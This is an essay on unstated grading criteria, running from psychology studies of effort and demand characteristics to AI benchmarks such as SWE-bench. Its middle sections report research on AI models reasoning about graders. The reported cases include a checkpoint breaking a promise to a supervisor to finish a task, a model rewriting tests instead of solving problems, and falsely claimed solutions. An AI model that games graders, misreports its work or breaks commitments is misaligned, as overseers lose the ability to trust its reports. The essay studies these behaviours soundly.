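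Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among 167 business students, whose classmates rated their performance as team members. The classmates used the same 13 items, such as how well a student coordinated work with the group, to rate ordinary weeks of term and a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability predicted both sets of ratings, but motivation predicted only those for the ordinary weeks. The motivation measures covered only 79 of the students, partly because the attacks of 11 September 2001 interrupted the interviews.

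Other field results are harder to interpret. Witt and Spitzmüller, in *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007), found that mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees. Klehe and Latham object that this study, like several others, used measures of different constructs for the two kinds of performance. If the maximum measure is a test of knowledge and the typical one is a supervisor's rating, they would correlate differently with intelligence whatever the instructions. Sackett complained in 2007 that few field studies had measured both reliably, at the same time, with the same method and at the same level of specificity. Some of the gap between 0.42 and a perfect correlation must come from such mismatches, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

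### Paying people to try harder

An intelligence test is supposed to measure people's best performance, but people who take one for a research study have little reason to care about the result. *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments with a total of 2,008 participants, some of whom were randomly offered a reward for doing well. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in groups that started below the population average and 0.26 in groups that started above it.

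Observers also watched videos of 251 boys taking a test and rated how hard each was trying. Taking motivation into account weakened the relationship between the boys' IQ scores and how their lives turned out, especially outside school. Some of the test's apparent ability to predict those outcomes may have come from measuring the boys' willingness to sit still and work rather than their intelligence.

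The 10-point estimate has not held up well. The pooled experiments included work by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to submitting false data in connection with research grants. Bates and Gignac (2022), in *Effort Impacts IQ Test Scores in a Minor Way*, ran three new randomised experiments on 1,201 adults in total. None showed a statistically significant effect of payment, and larger payments did not raise scores more than smaller ones. Together the experiments gave an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points.

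Bates and Gignac did find, in separate studies of about 3,000 people, that those who reported trying harder scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.28. This does not show that effort raised the scores, because people who find a test easy may be more inclined to keep going, or may judge afterwards that they must have tried hard. Their participants were healthy adult volunteers, whereas many people in the older experiments were children, some in special education. The smaller figure is the better estimate for cooperative adults, but it does not rule out a larger effect among people who see no point in the test.

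These payments changed how much people wanted to meet a criterion that was already clear, which seems to matter little for cooperative adults. The creative instruction changed what people were aiming for, and its effect on originality was several times as large. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a tester with limited time would probably do better to clarify the criterion than to increase the incentives.

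### The Kpelle sorting story

In a well-known story from Liberia, test-takers tried hard but had a different idea of what a good answer was. *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (1971), by Cole, Gay, Glick and Sharp, describes experiments on memory and classification among the Kpelle, a mainly farming people. In one task, the experimenter gave people 20 familiar objects from four categories, such as foods and tools, and asked them to put together the ones that belonged together. Western psychologists of the time regarded sorting by category as the more advanced response.

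Later writers generally trace the story to Joseph Glick's 1975 chapter, *Cognitive Development in Cross-Cultural Perspective*. In Glick's account, people sorted the objects into ten pairs rather than four groups. They put a knife with an orange because the knife cuts it, and a potato with a hoe. They often added that a wise man would do it this way. An exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, and they made four neat piles, with the foods in one and the tools in another.

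This is an anecdote, and Glick doesn't report how many people were asked the question about the fool, how many of them changed their sorting, or what anyone in a comparison group did. Retellings tend to present it as an experiment on the Kpelle as a whole, which it wasn't. Still, one person making the four piles on request is enough to show that the first sorting did not reveal an inability to sort by category. We need the systematic experiments to tell how common that ability was.

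If Glick's account is right, the Kpelle farmers had their own standard of good work, and it conflicted with the grader's. In the other cases, the rats had no reason to hurry, and some of the people in the creativity studies didn't know that originality counted. An agent that leaves a changelog alone because good engineers don't make edits nobody requested would be in much the same position as the farmers. The tester would probably need to tell it that they wanted something else, and a general appeal to do its best might only make it follow its own standard more carefully.

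### From people to agents

The size of these effects is almost no guide to how far an undisclosed criterion will lower an agent's score. A model does not get bored after an hour of looking up prices, and it has no use for a fee. An offer of money may change its output, but only as any other change to the prompt's wording might. The closest counterpart to effort is the amount of computation a run may use, which the tester or the developer largely controls.

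A model instead has a set of defaults from training. These can resemble low motivation, for instance when an agent stops as soon as the visible error disappears, but they produce a different pattern in the data. Motivation varies among people and from day to day, so it appears partly as scatter in the scores. A single model has the same defaults in every run. If training has taught it to make the smallest change that satisfies a request, it may skip the documentation every time, and that consistency will look like a firm limit on what it can do.

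On the other hand, agents make it much easier to run the comparison that Sackett wanted. A person who has done a task once is more practised or more tired the second time, and cannot forget having heard the criterion. A tester can run the same model twice from identical copies of the environment, with no memory of the first run, and change only one sentence of the instructions. The tester also has to keep the grader the same, or the result will have the same weakness as the comparison between rated creativity and the number of ideas.

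The TiGanEval results suggested that an agent can satisfy a hidden criterion through habits that happen to suit it, much as people in the incidental-learning experiments remembered words by judging how pleasant they were. The same habits may fail on a task with a different criterion. Before crediting an agent with inferring the criterion, a tester would want to see its behaviour change when the evidence about the criterion changes. Even then, the agent might be responding to signs that it is being tested, a possibility that psychologists study as demand characteristics.

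Correlations between benchmarks need similar care. As in the invented creativity example, a hidden criterion can make a benchmark correlate more strongly with other measures of general capability. Its designers might take that correlation as evidence that the benchmark measures skill at the work itself.

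## What happens when a test-taker guesses what the tester wants?

Participants in an experiment usually try to work out what it is for, and their guess can change what they do. Psychologists have worried about this since at least the early 1960s, and have found ways to detect the effect and put bounds on its size. AI models trained extensively with automatic grading also reason about what a grader will reward, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how much this changes the models' behaviour.

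### Orne's "good subject"

Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. He needed a task that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse or soon abandon, but he could not find one, as he recounts in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962).

In one attempt, the experimenter gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card told people to tear up every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. Most carried on for several hours, and afterwards said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These trials were informal, with three or four people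 in each group, but they show how much people will do once they have agreed to be in an experiment.

Orne thought that participants want the study to succeed and want to be a "good subject", which they take to mean behaving as the hypothesis predicts. They therefore try to work out the study's true purpose and respond to it. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis, taken together, the experiment's "demand characteristics". These cues can include campus rumours, the laboratory's appearance and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment will realise that the experimenter expects a change.

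Orne suspected that cues to an experiment's purpose work best when they convey it without being obvious. A participant who knows exactly what the experimenter hopes to see may lean toward the opposite response in an effort to be honest.

His main remedy was to ask participants what they thought the study was about. The experimenter should begin with an open question, refuse to accept "I don't know", and turn to specifics only much later. Without this persistence, both sides have reason to keep quiet, because a participant who admits to having guessed the hypothesis may spoil the data. If participants' behaviour follows their guesses more closely than the experimental treatment, the guesses are probably the cause.

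But people might also infer the hypothesis from their own behaviour. To rule this out, Orne recommended describing the procedure to a separate group who never go through it and asking them what the experimenter is trying to prove. If this group can predict how real participants behave, demand characteristics are a plausible explanation for that behaviour.

Orne also tested the idea directly with a mock sensory deprivation experiment. In real ones, people spend hours with very little to see or hear. His participants instead spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The other had no button, and the experimenter told them they were only a control group. Of 14 measures, 13 differed in the direction Orne predicted, six of them significantly by a lenient 10% standard. Some of the effects that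 researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation may therefore have come from the panic button and release forms.

### How large are demand effects?

In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied what participants were told or led to believe about the hypothesis. On average, these cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

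Effects varied widely around the average of 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them. The true effect in a new comparison could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them would go against the hypothesis. A researcher cannot correct for demand by subtracting 0.21 from a result, because in some studies the cues will have hidden a real effect instead of creating a false one.

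### Bounding the effect by pushing both ways

Asking people what they guessed does not reveal what they would have done without guessing. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, address this by adding their own cues about what the experimenter wants.

The dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, illustrates how guessing what the experimenter wants can distort a result. Suppose that a participant with $10 would naturally give $4, whether or not the recipient knows that a choice is being made. In a version where the recipient knows, the participant infers that the experimenter hopes for generosity and gives $5. In a version where the recipient doesn't know, the participant infers that the experimenter expects selfishness and gives nothing. The experimenter reports that the recipient's knowledge raises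 giving by $5, when the true effect is zero. Assigning people to the two versions at random does not remove the error, because the feature that differs between the versions is also the cue to what the experimenter wants.

To bound the natural amount, call it a, the experimenter adds one sentence to the instructions. Some people read that the researchers expect participants to give more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expect them to give less. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the average amounts that these two groups give. If each push is strong enough to outweigh whatever cue was already in the design, then

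a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

The same reasoning bounds the difference between two versions of an experiment, numbered 0 and 1. The smallest difference consistent with the data is a₁⁻ − a₀⁺, and the largest is a₁⁺ − a₀⁻.

De Quidt and colleagues use a model of belief to work out how strong the push has to be. Let the participant's belief run from −1 (certain that the experimenter wants a low action) to 1 (certain that the experimenter wants a high one). If a hidden cue of strength c points up and a push of strength t points down, the resulting belief is

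(c − t) / (1 − ct)

With a hidden cue of c = 0.3 and a push of t = 0.6, the belief is −0.37, so the participant gives less than the natural amount and a⁻ is a valid lower bound. With a push of only 0.2, the belief is still positive (0.11), so the participant gives too much and both bounds lie above the natural amount. The push must therefore be at least as informative as the hidden cue. Participants must also believe the push, so the method fails if they are used to second-guessing experimenters.

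De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people on 11 standard tasks. They used a weak push, which stated what the researchers expected, and a strong push, such as "You will do us a favor if you give more". In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, for either no extra pay or one cent per 100 points, so the researchers could bound the effect of pay on effort. The table gives all results in standard deviations.

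| | Weak push | Strong push |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between upward and downward pushes | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Range across the tasks | near 0 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Bounds on the effect of pay on effort | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 1.21 |

Even the wide bounds exclude zero, so demand alone cannot explain why paid participants pressed faster. When the researchers had people play a game before and after a strong push, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change, and 5% moved in the opposite direction. The remaining doubt is whether the weak push is more informative than the hidden cues in a typical study. De Quidt and colleagues judge that it is, but nobody can check this directly because nobody observes the natural action.

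Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, repeated the dictator game with the weak push and also asked people what they thought the hypothesis was. Of those who read that the researchers expected more giving, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 14% of those who read nothing and 7% of those who read the opposite. Yet the three groups gave 35, 32 and 31 cents out of a dollar, which were not significantly different. A moral dilemma and a study of attitudes towards groups gave similar results. Across all three experiments (2,252 participants in total), the positive push moved responses by 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.17.

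This is good evidence that knowing the hypothesis is often not enough to change what people do. It is weaker evidence against the earlier dictator-game result, because the interval for that game alone (−0.04 to 0.31) includes the 0.26 that de Quidt and colleagues found. Many people who read the cue didn't report the hypothesis it stated, which would dilute any effect. Woodley and colleagues note that most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested students in person, and that the effects were smaller online. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the likely impact on experiments is limited and that good design usually deals with it.

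### Models that reason about how they will be graded

Reinforcement learning can strongly encourage a language model to attend to how it is graded. An automatic process scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that can identify what the process rewards will tend to score well on many different tasks.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The term applies whether or not the model thinks it is in a test,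 and whether or not its guess is right.

To measure it, they had an automatic monitor read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before acting, and mark the runs that contained such reasoning. They compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. All came from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The tests included both scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour and OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering tasks.

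Metagaming increased on both the alignment scenarios and the capability tests. A narrower kind of reasoning, which explicitly mentions being in a test of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment scenarios but stayed at zero on the capability tests. A tester who looked only for remarks such as "this is an alignment test" would therefore have missed the increase in reasoning about graders on the capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming, because in at least one scenario metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

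One coding scenario gives the agent a software problem that cannot be solved and records whether it falsely claims to have solved it. The late checkpoint's chain of thought included questions about whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted and what else they might check. The task didn't mention such tests, but many real benchmarks have them. An agent that suspects there are hidden tests may handle cases the user never listed, which would look like good criterion inference, but it may also spend its effort on tests that don't exist.

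Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of runs of this scenario at the late checkpoint and 58.3% in the released version of o3, but in a scenario about falsifying records it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. The monitor rarely found metagaming in ordinary use, and a manual check confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent.

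Reading a chain of thought is the closest counterpart to Orne's inquiry, and it avoids one of his worries: because the model writes its guess before it acts, it cannot have inferred the guess from its own finished work. But the chain of thought can leave the guess out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports on two o3 checkpoints in tests designed to bring out this behaviour. The models reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions must have occurred without such reasoning in the chain of thought.

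The opposite mismatch also occurs. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, the model considered more and more possibilities for what the environment rewarded, but it misbehaved at about the same rate at the end as at the start. As with Woodley's participants, a theory about the tester does not always affect what the test-taker does.

### Is this anything more than ordinary inference?

Some readers of this work object that the concept of metagaming treats a normal part of reading as peculiar. A model receives only text, and any capable reader considers who might have written a text and why, to resolve whatever is unclear. Whether grading lies "outside the story" depends on what the writer had in mind. One tester may regard thoughts about grading as irrelevant, while another may send almost the same prompt and want the agent to consider how somebody will assess its work, since that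 is part of doing the job well. The model cannot tell which tester it has without first thinking about the tester, which the definition already counts as metagaming.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that their definition of metagaming is loose and could be improved, but they maintain that it describes something real. In many of their examples, the model reasons about monitoring or rewards even though the task doesn't mention either. They regard this as broadly useful reasoning that "does not in itself cause harm" rather than as misbehaviour, and they found no sign that the model had taken on a malicious character.

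For capability evaluations, the objection is largely right. If a grader scores requirements that the instructions leave out, asking what will be checked is a sensible way to find them. An agent fixing the export function in the bug-fix example would do better if it wondered whether anyone would look at the changelog. So a high rate of metagaming is not a sign that a capability score is contaminated. The tester needs to know whether the agent's beliefs about the grader change its work, and counting sentences that suggest metagaming cannot establish that.

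### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues directly measured reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader prefers. A model that always writes tidy code because training rewarded tidy code is reward-seeking in this sense only if it would write differently after learning that the grader's preferences had changed.

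When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. Orne's cues could backfire in a similar way when they were too obvious. To make the model believe the preference was real, the researchers instead trained it further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that presented the preference as fact. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model could not copy an example.

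Their first attempts changed one of a model's beliefs at a time and failed. They had trained models to please a known party and expected each model to respond most to that party's preferences. Instead, the models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents stating that European law favoured a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership favoured it too.

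The final design removes this ambiguity by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each writes comprehensions:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

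A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. When averaging over many tasks, the team measured the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a habit that a model already shows 98% of the time can rise by at most two points.

Højmark and colleagues' method resembles that of de Quidt and colleagues, who also push behaviour in opposite directions and record the difference. De Quidt and colleagues use the difference to set an upper limit on how far experimenter demand could have biased a result, whereas Højmark and colleagues treat the difference as the result.

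The researchers tested the method on models trained to please either the grader, the user or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it measured the model trained to please users as slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but also conveniently avoids faulting the method.

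They then tested four checkpoints from o3's capability training on 14 coding evaluations, with three neutral choices of style. The average gap in the grader's favour rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party they set against the grader. The gaps changed much less when they set users, leadership and European law against one another. More reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

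The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on agentic programming exercises, which are closer to the capability tests discussed here. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the model may recall the planted beliefs less often in agentic settings. Another possibility is that beliefs about graders matter less when the work is more demanding.

Another experiment used the method on a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. A tester who ran only one version of the late checkpoint would have reported either a serious honesty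 problem or a mild one, depending on the version.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problems. The average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

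These results show that beliefs about a grader can cause large changes in output. Counting remarks in a chain of thought could not show this. But the evidence about o3 concerns one training run and checkpoints without safety training, not the model OpenAI released. The further training could also have changed the models in other ways. And the recipe needed so much adjustment that, with a new model, a gap near zero might only mean that the model had not acquired the beliefs.

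### What carries over to capability scores

The style choices in the experiment closely resemble unstated criteria, since a grader might check a house rule about quotation marks without saying so. An agent that learned in training to expect graders to prefer double quotes would satisfy a rule requiring them without reading the existing code, and would break the opposite rule just as reliably. In the model with q and a, this expectation raises q on one benchmark and lowers it on another, although the agent's skill at inferring requirements is the same in both. An agent may therefore have an advantage on benchmarks whose graders resemble the ones it trained with.

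In other respects, the agent's situation differs from that of Orne's participants. A demand cue gives people an aim that the experimenter would prefer them not to have, so the data become less trustworthy when they guess correctly. An agent that isn't told the criterion lacks an aim it needs, and guessing correctly moves its score closer to what it can do. A tester who wants to measure execution therefore discloses the criterion, whereas a psychologist hides the hypothesis. If the tester wants to know what the agent does by default, though, a sentence about documentation would itself act as a demand cue.

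Like the effects of instructions on ability tests, the average effect of 0.21 standard deviations is a poor guide to how much a correct guess would add to an agent's score. Almost anyone in a dictator game can give a stranger more money once they want to, but an agent that guesses that a grader will check how its code handles network failures still has to write code that handles them.

Wrong guesses are a more useful comparison because they can distort results in both fields. Woodley and colleagues describe a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link the games to aggression. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model being tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions. The model correctly recognises that it is being tested, but wrongly concludes that the grader rewards following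 instructions. It then fails a test it might have passed if it had thought only about the request.

Stray information in a prompt can produce a similar case. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A block of data in the prompt appeared to describe a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. If the real grader had checked whether the answer followed the user's request, the model would have scored zero on a very easy task.

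The formula p = qa + (1 − q)b omits this possibility because it assumes that an agent that misses the criterion has the same chance b of meeting it by accident, whatever it does instead. An agent that pursues a wrong theory may do worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.95 and b is 0.30, but the chance of success is only 0.05 when the agent aims at the wrong thing. An agent that never guesses what the grader wants, and picks up the criterion from the task half the time, passes 62.5% of the time. An agent that always guesses, and is right 60% of the time, passes only 59% of the time. It would have to be right about 64% of the time to match the first agent.

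A low score on an undisclosed criterion may therefore come from an agent that thought hard about what the tester wanted but guessed wrong. If the agent in the bug-fix example has learned from training that graders run tests and ignore everything else, it may skip the changelog line as wasted effort and lose the 30 points for documentation.

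## How often are agents failed for requirements nobody stated?

The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from issues, or problem reports, that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the repair, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then grade the patch, which must pass them all. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken.

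The projects' own developers wrote these tests, mostly to confirm the fix they had just made. A test may therefore depend on a name or wording that they chose while writing the fix and that does not appear in the issue.

### The 2024 filtering

OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether its models could act autonomously at a risky level, and it suspected that unfair tasks made the models look less able than they were. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how under-specified each issue was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 on either measure from any one reviewer was enough to remove the task.

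The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for under-specified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3%. In one discarded task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had reported that a function ignored an option called `copy`. To pass, an agent had to make the function warn users that the option was being phased out, using the exact wording the developers had chosen after a discussion the agent couldn't read.

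The one-vote rule inflates these figures, and OpenAI said the filtering was probably overzealous. If each reviewer had wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, independently of the others, the rule would have removed 27% of the sound tasks. But the filtering did remove some flawed tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the new set, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so a shift towards easier tasks can't explain the whole gain.

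### Two requirements that survived the filter

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Two of the tasks described in its report, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), show how a hidden requirement can get past three human reviewers.

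The first comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of how a program is organised. A user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes declaring what kind of value something is, such as text. The developers who added this feature put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. If an agent gives its own function a different name, the import fails, none of the tests in the file can run, and the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

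The name is an arbitrary detail, like the file name NOTES-7.txt in the invented bug fix, so q and b are both close to zero. Stating the name in the instructions would give away very little of the solution.

The second task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses x = 0, which is a correct answer whenever a is a multiple of p. The developers' fix resolved this report and two others, and also made the function work when p is not prime. Agents see only the one report, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the reported problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

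An agent might try the function on numbers that aren't prime and notice that it fails. It would still have no reason to think the user wanted this fixed, and many developers would object to a patch that went so far beyond the request. Disclosure would also affect this task differently from the Pylint task. Adding the two missing reports to the instructions would give the agent more work, so a comparison of scores before and after would mix the effects of a clearer goal and a harder job.

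### What share of SWE-bench Verified is faulty?

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
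|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on an unstated detail, as with `get_annotation` | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests cover functions nobody requested, as in the SymPy task | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model, o3, had trouble with them, so unfair tasks are overrepresented. The audit established faults in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, and o3 may have passed some faulty ones because it happened to make the same choices as the original developers.

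Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many of the full set of 500 tasks were over-specified. They gave two language models each task's instructions and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. A task counted as over-specified only if both models answered no. On tasks already classified from other evidence, most of them clear cases, this method caught 89% of the over-specified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the full set. The 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

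Agents might fail flagged tasks simply because the tasks are hard. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the requirements in question and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, of which 61% then passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches they inspected from this comparison group had fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test rightly covered. Some of the 61% must also be false acceptances. If all of them were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, so this gain is best read as an upper limit.

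### Why did maintainers find so few unfair rejections?

A much smaller check seems to contradict these results. As part of a larger study of whether maintainers would accept agents' work, maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the automatic tests had rejected. They found valid work on only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 18%, and the researchers did not pick the patches at random. The two investigations also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch. The maintainers asked whether a particular rejected patch was good, and a patch can be wrong even when the tests are unfair. The maintainers also had a high standard. In the same study, they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted.

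The agents' overall ability matters too. The agents in the maintainers' study were released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and solved roughly a third to two-thirds of the tasks. If an agent failed 250 of the 500 tasks, including all 82 faulty ones, the faulty tasks would make up 33% of its failures. If 61% of its patches for the faulty tasks fixed the problem, and maintainers accepted 68% of those fixes, they would find acceptable work on about 14% of the issues it failed. That is between three and four issues out of 27, and a result of one or none would occur by chance about one time in ten. The two findings are therefore compatible, although the maintainers' result favours the lower estimates of how much good work the tests reject.

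The same arithmetic shows why the problem became urgent only in 2026. If an agent fails 100 tasks instead of 250, the faulty tasks could make up as much as 82% of its failures. Unstated requirements are a modest source of error for a middling agent, but they may account for most of the gap between a top agent's score and 100%.

A firmer reconciliation would require knowing which of the 27 issues OpenAI considered faulty. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the company published its conclusions without the labels for individual tasks.

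### SWE-bench Pro and faults in both directions

OpenAI's first audit recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and come with written requirements as well as a description of the problem. Leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

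This time an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two reviews. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its own environment, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit, but they exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

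Three of OpenAI's four fault categories lower scores by causing false rejections: tests that enforce unstated details, instructions that omit requirements an agent could not reasonably infer, and instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth raises scores, because tests that check too little can let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If each task counts once under its main fault, score-lowering faults affect 24.7% of tasks in one review and 23.3% in the other. The reviewers therefore disagreed mainly about how many tests were too weak.

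Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, has since repaired it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, 141 of them mainly because the tests required something the instructions didn't state. Another 262 had contradictory instructions or defects in the grading set-up, which can also fail good work. Only 56 had faults that favour the agent, either instructions that leaked the solution or tests that were too weak. These counts err on the high side, since many of the changes were precautions. The team amended 119 instructions to state a missing requirement, but only 25 of those amendments came from a flag that an engineer had confirmed. It made the rest in a final pass over the whole set.

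The repairs also allow a rough comparison between agents that were told a requirement and agents that weren't. One task concerns a security scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner can't read an application's name, the hidden test requires it to report "Sample", but agents that followed the original instructions reported "Sample.app". None of the agents the team ran on the old version passed. After Dan and colleagues added a phrase saying to remove the extension, all five systems they tested solved the task.

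They report 27 such repairs to instructions, 18 of them on tasks that every agent had previously failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them. The grading software improved at the same time and some of the systems were different, so the added instructions may not account for all of the improvement. To check that the new instructions were sufficient, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the text, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The best system now fails four of the 642 remaining tasks.

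### The rate depends on how the benchmark was made

Figures for SWE-bench and its successors don't apply to other benchmarks. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) searched the SWE-Milestone benchmark for hidden names and file paths that an agent could not infer, and found at least one in 25 of the 98 graded tasks. Parts of the code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed scores within individual projects but largely preserved the overall ranking of agents.

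Ding then examined four more benchmarks. In benchmarks whose instructions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, a third or more of the tasks had the problem. In benchmarks whose designers had screened the tasks, or written them to match the tests, almost none did. Unstated arbitrary details therefore come mostly from reusing tests that developers wrote for another purpose, and test designers can largely avoid them.

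SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since OpenAI did screen it. The 2024 reviewers had to imagine the different repairs that an unfair test might reject, while later auditors could spot faults much more easily by looking at real patches from capable agents. When Dan and colleagues had a language model examine failed runs of SWE-bench Pro, it flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of the instructions with the tests and reference solutions had missed.

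### Remembering the hidden requirement

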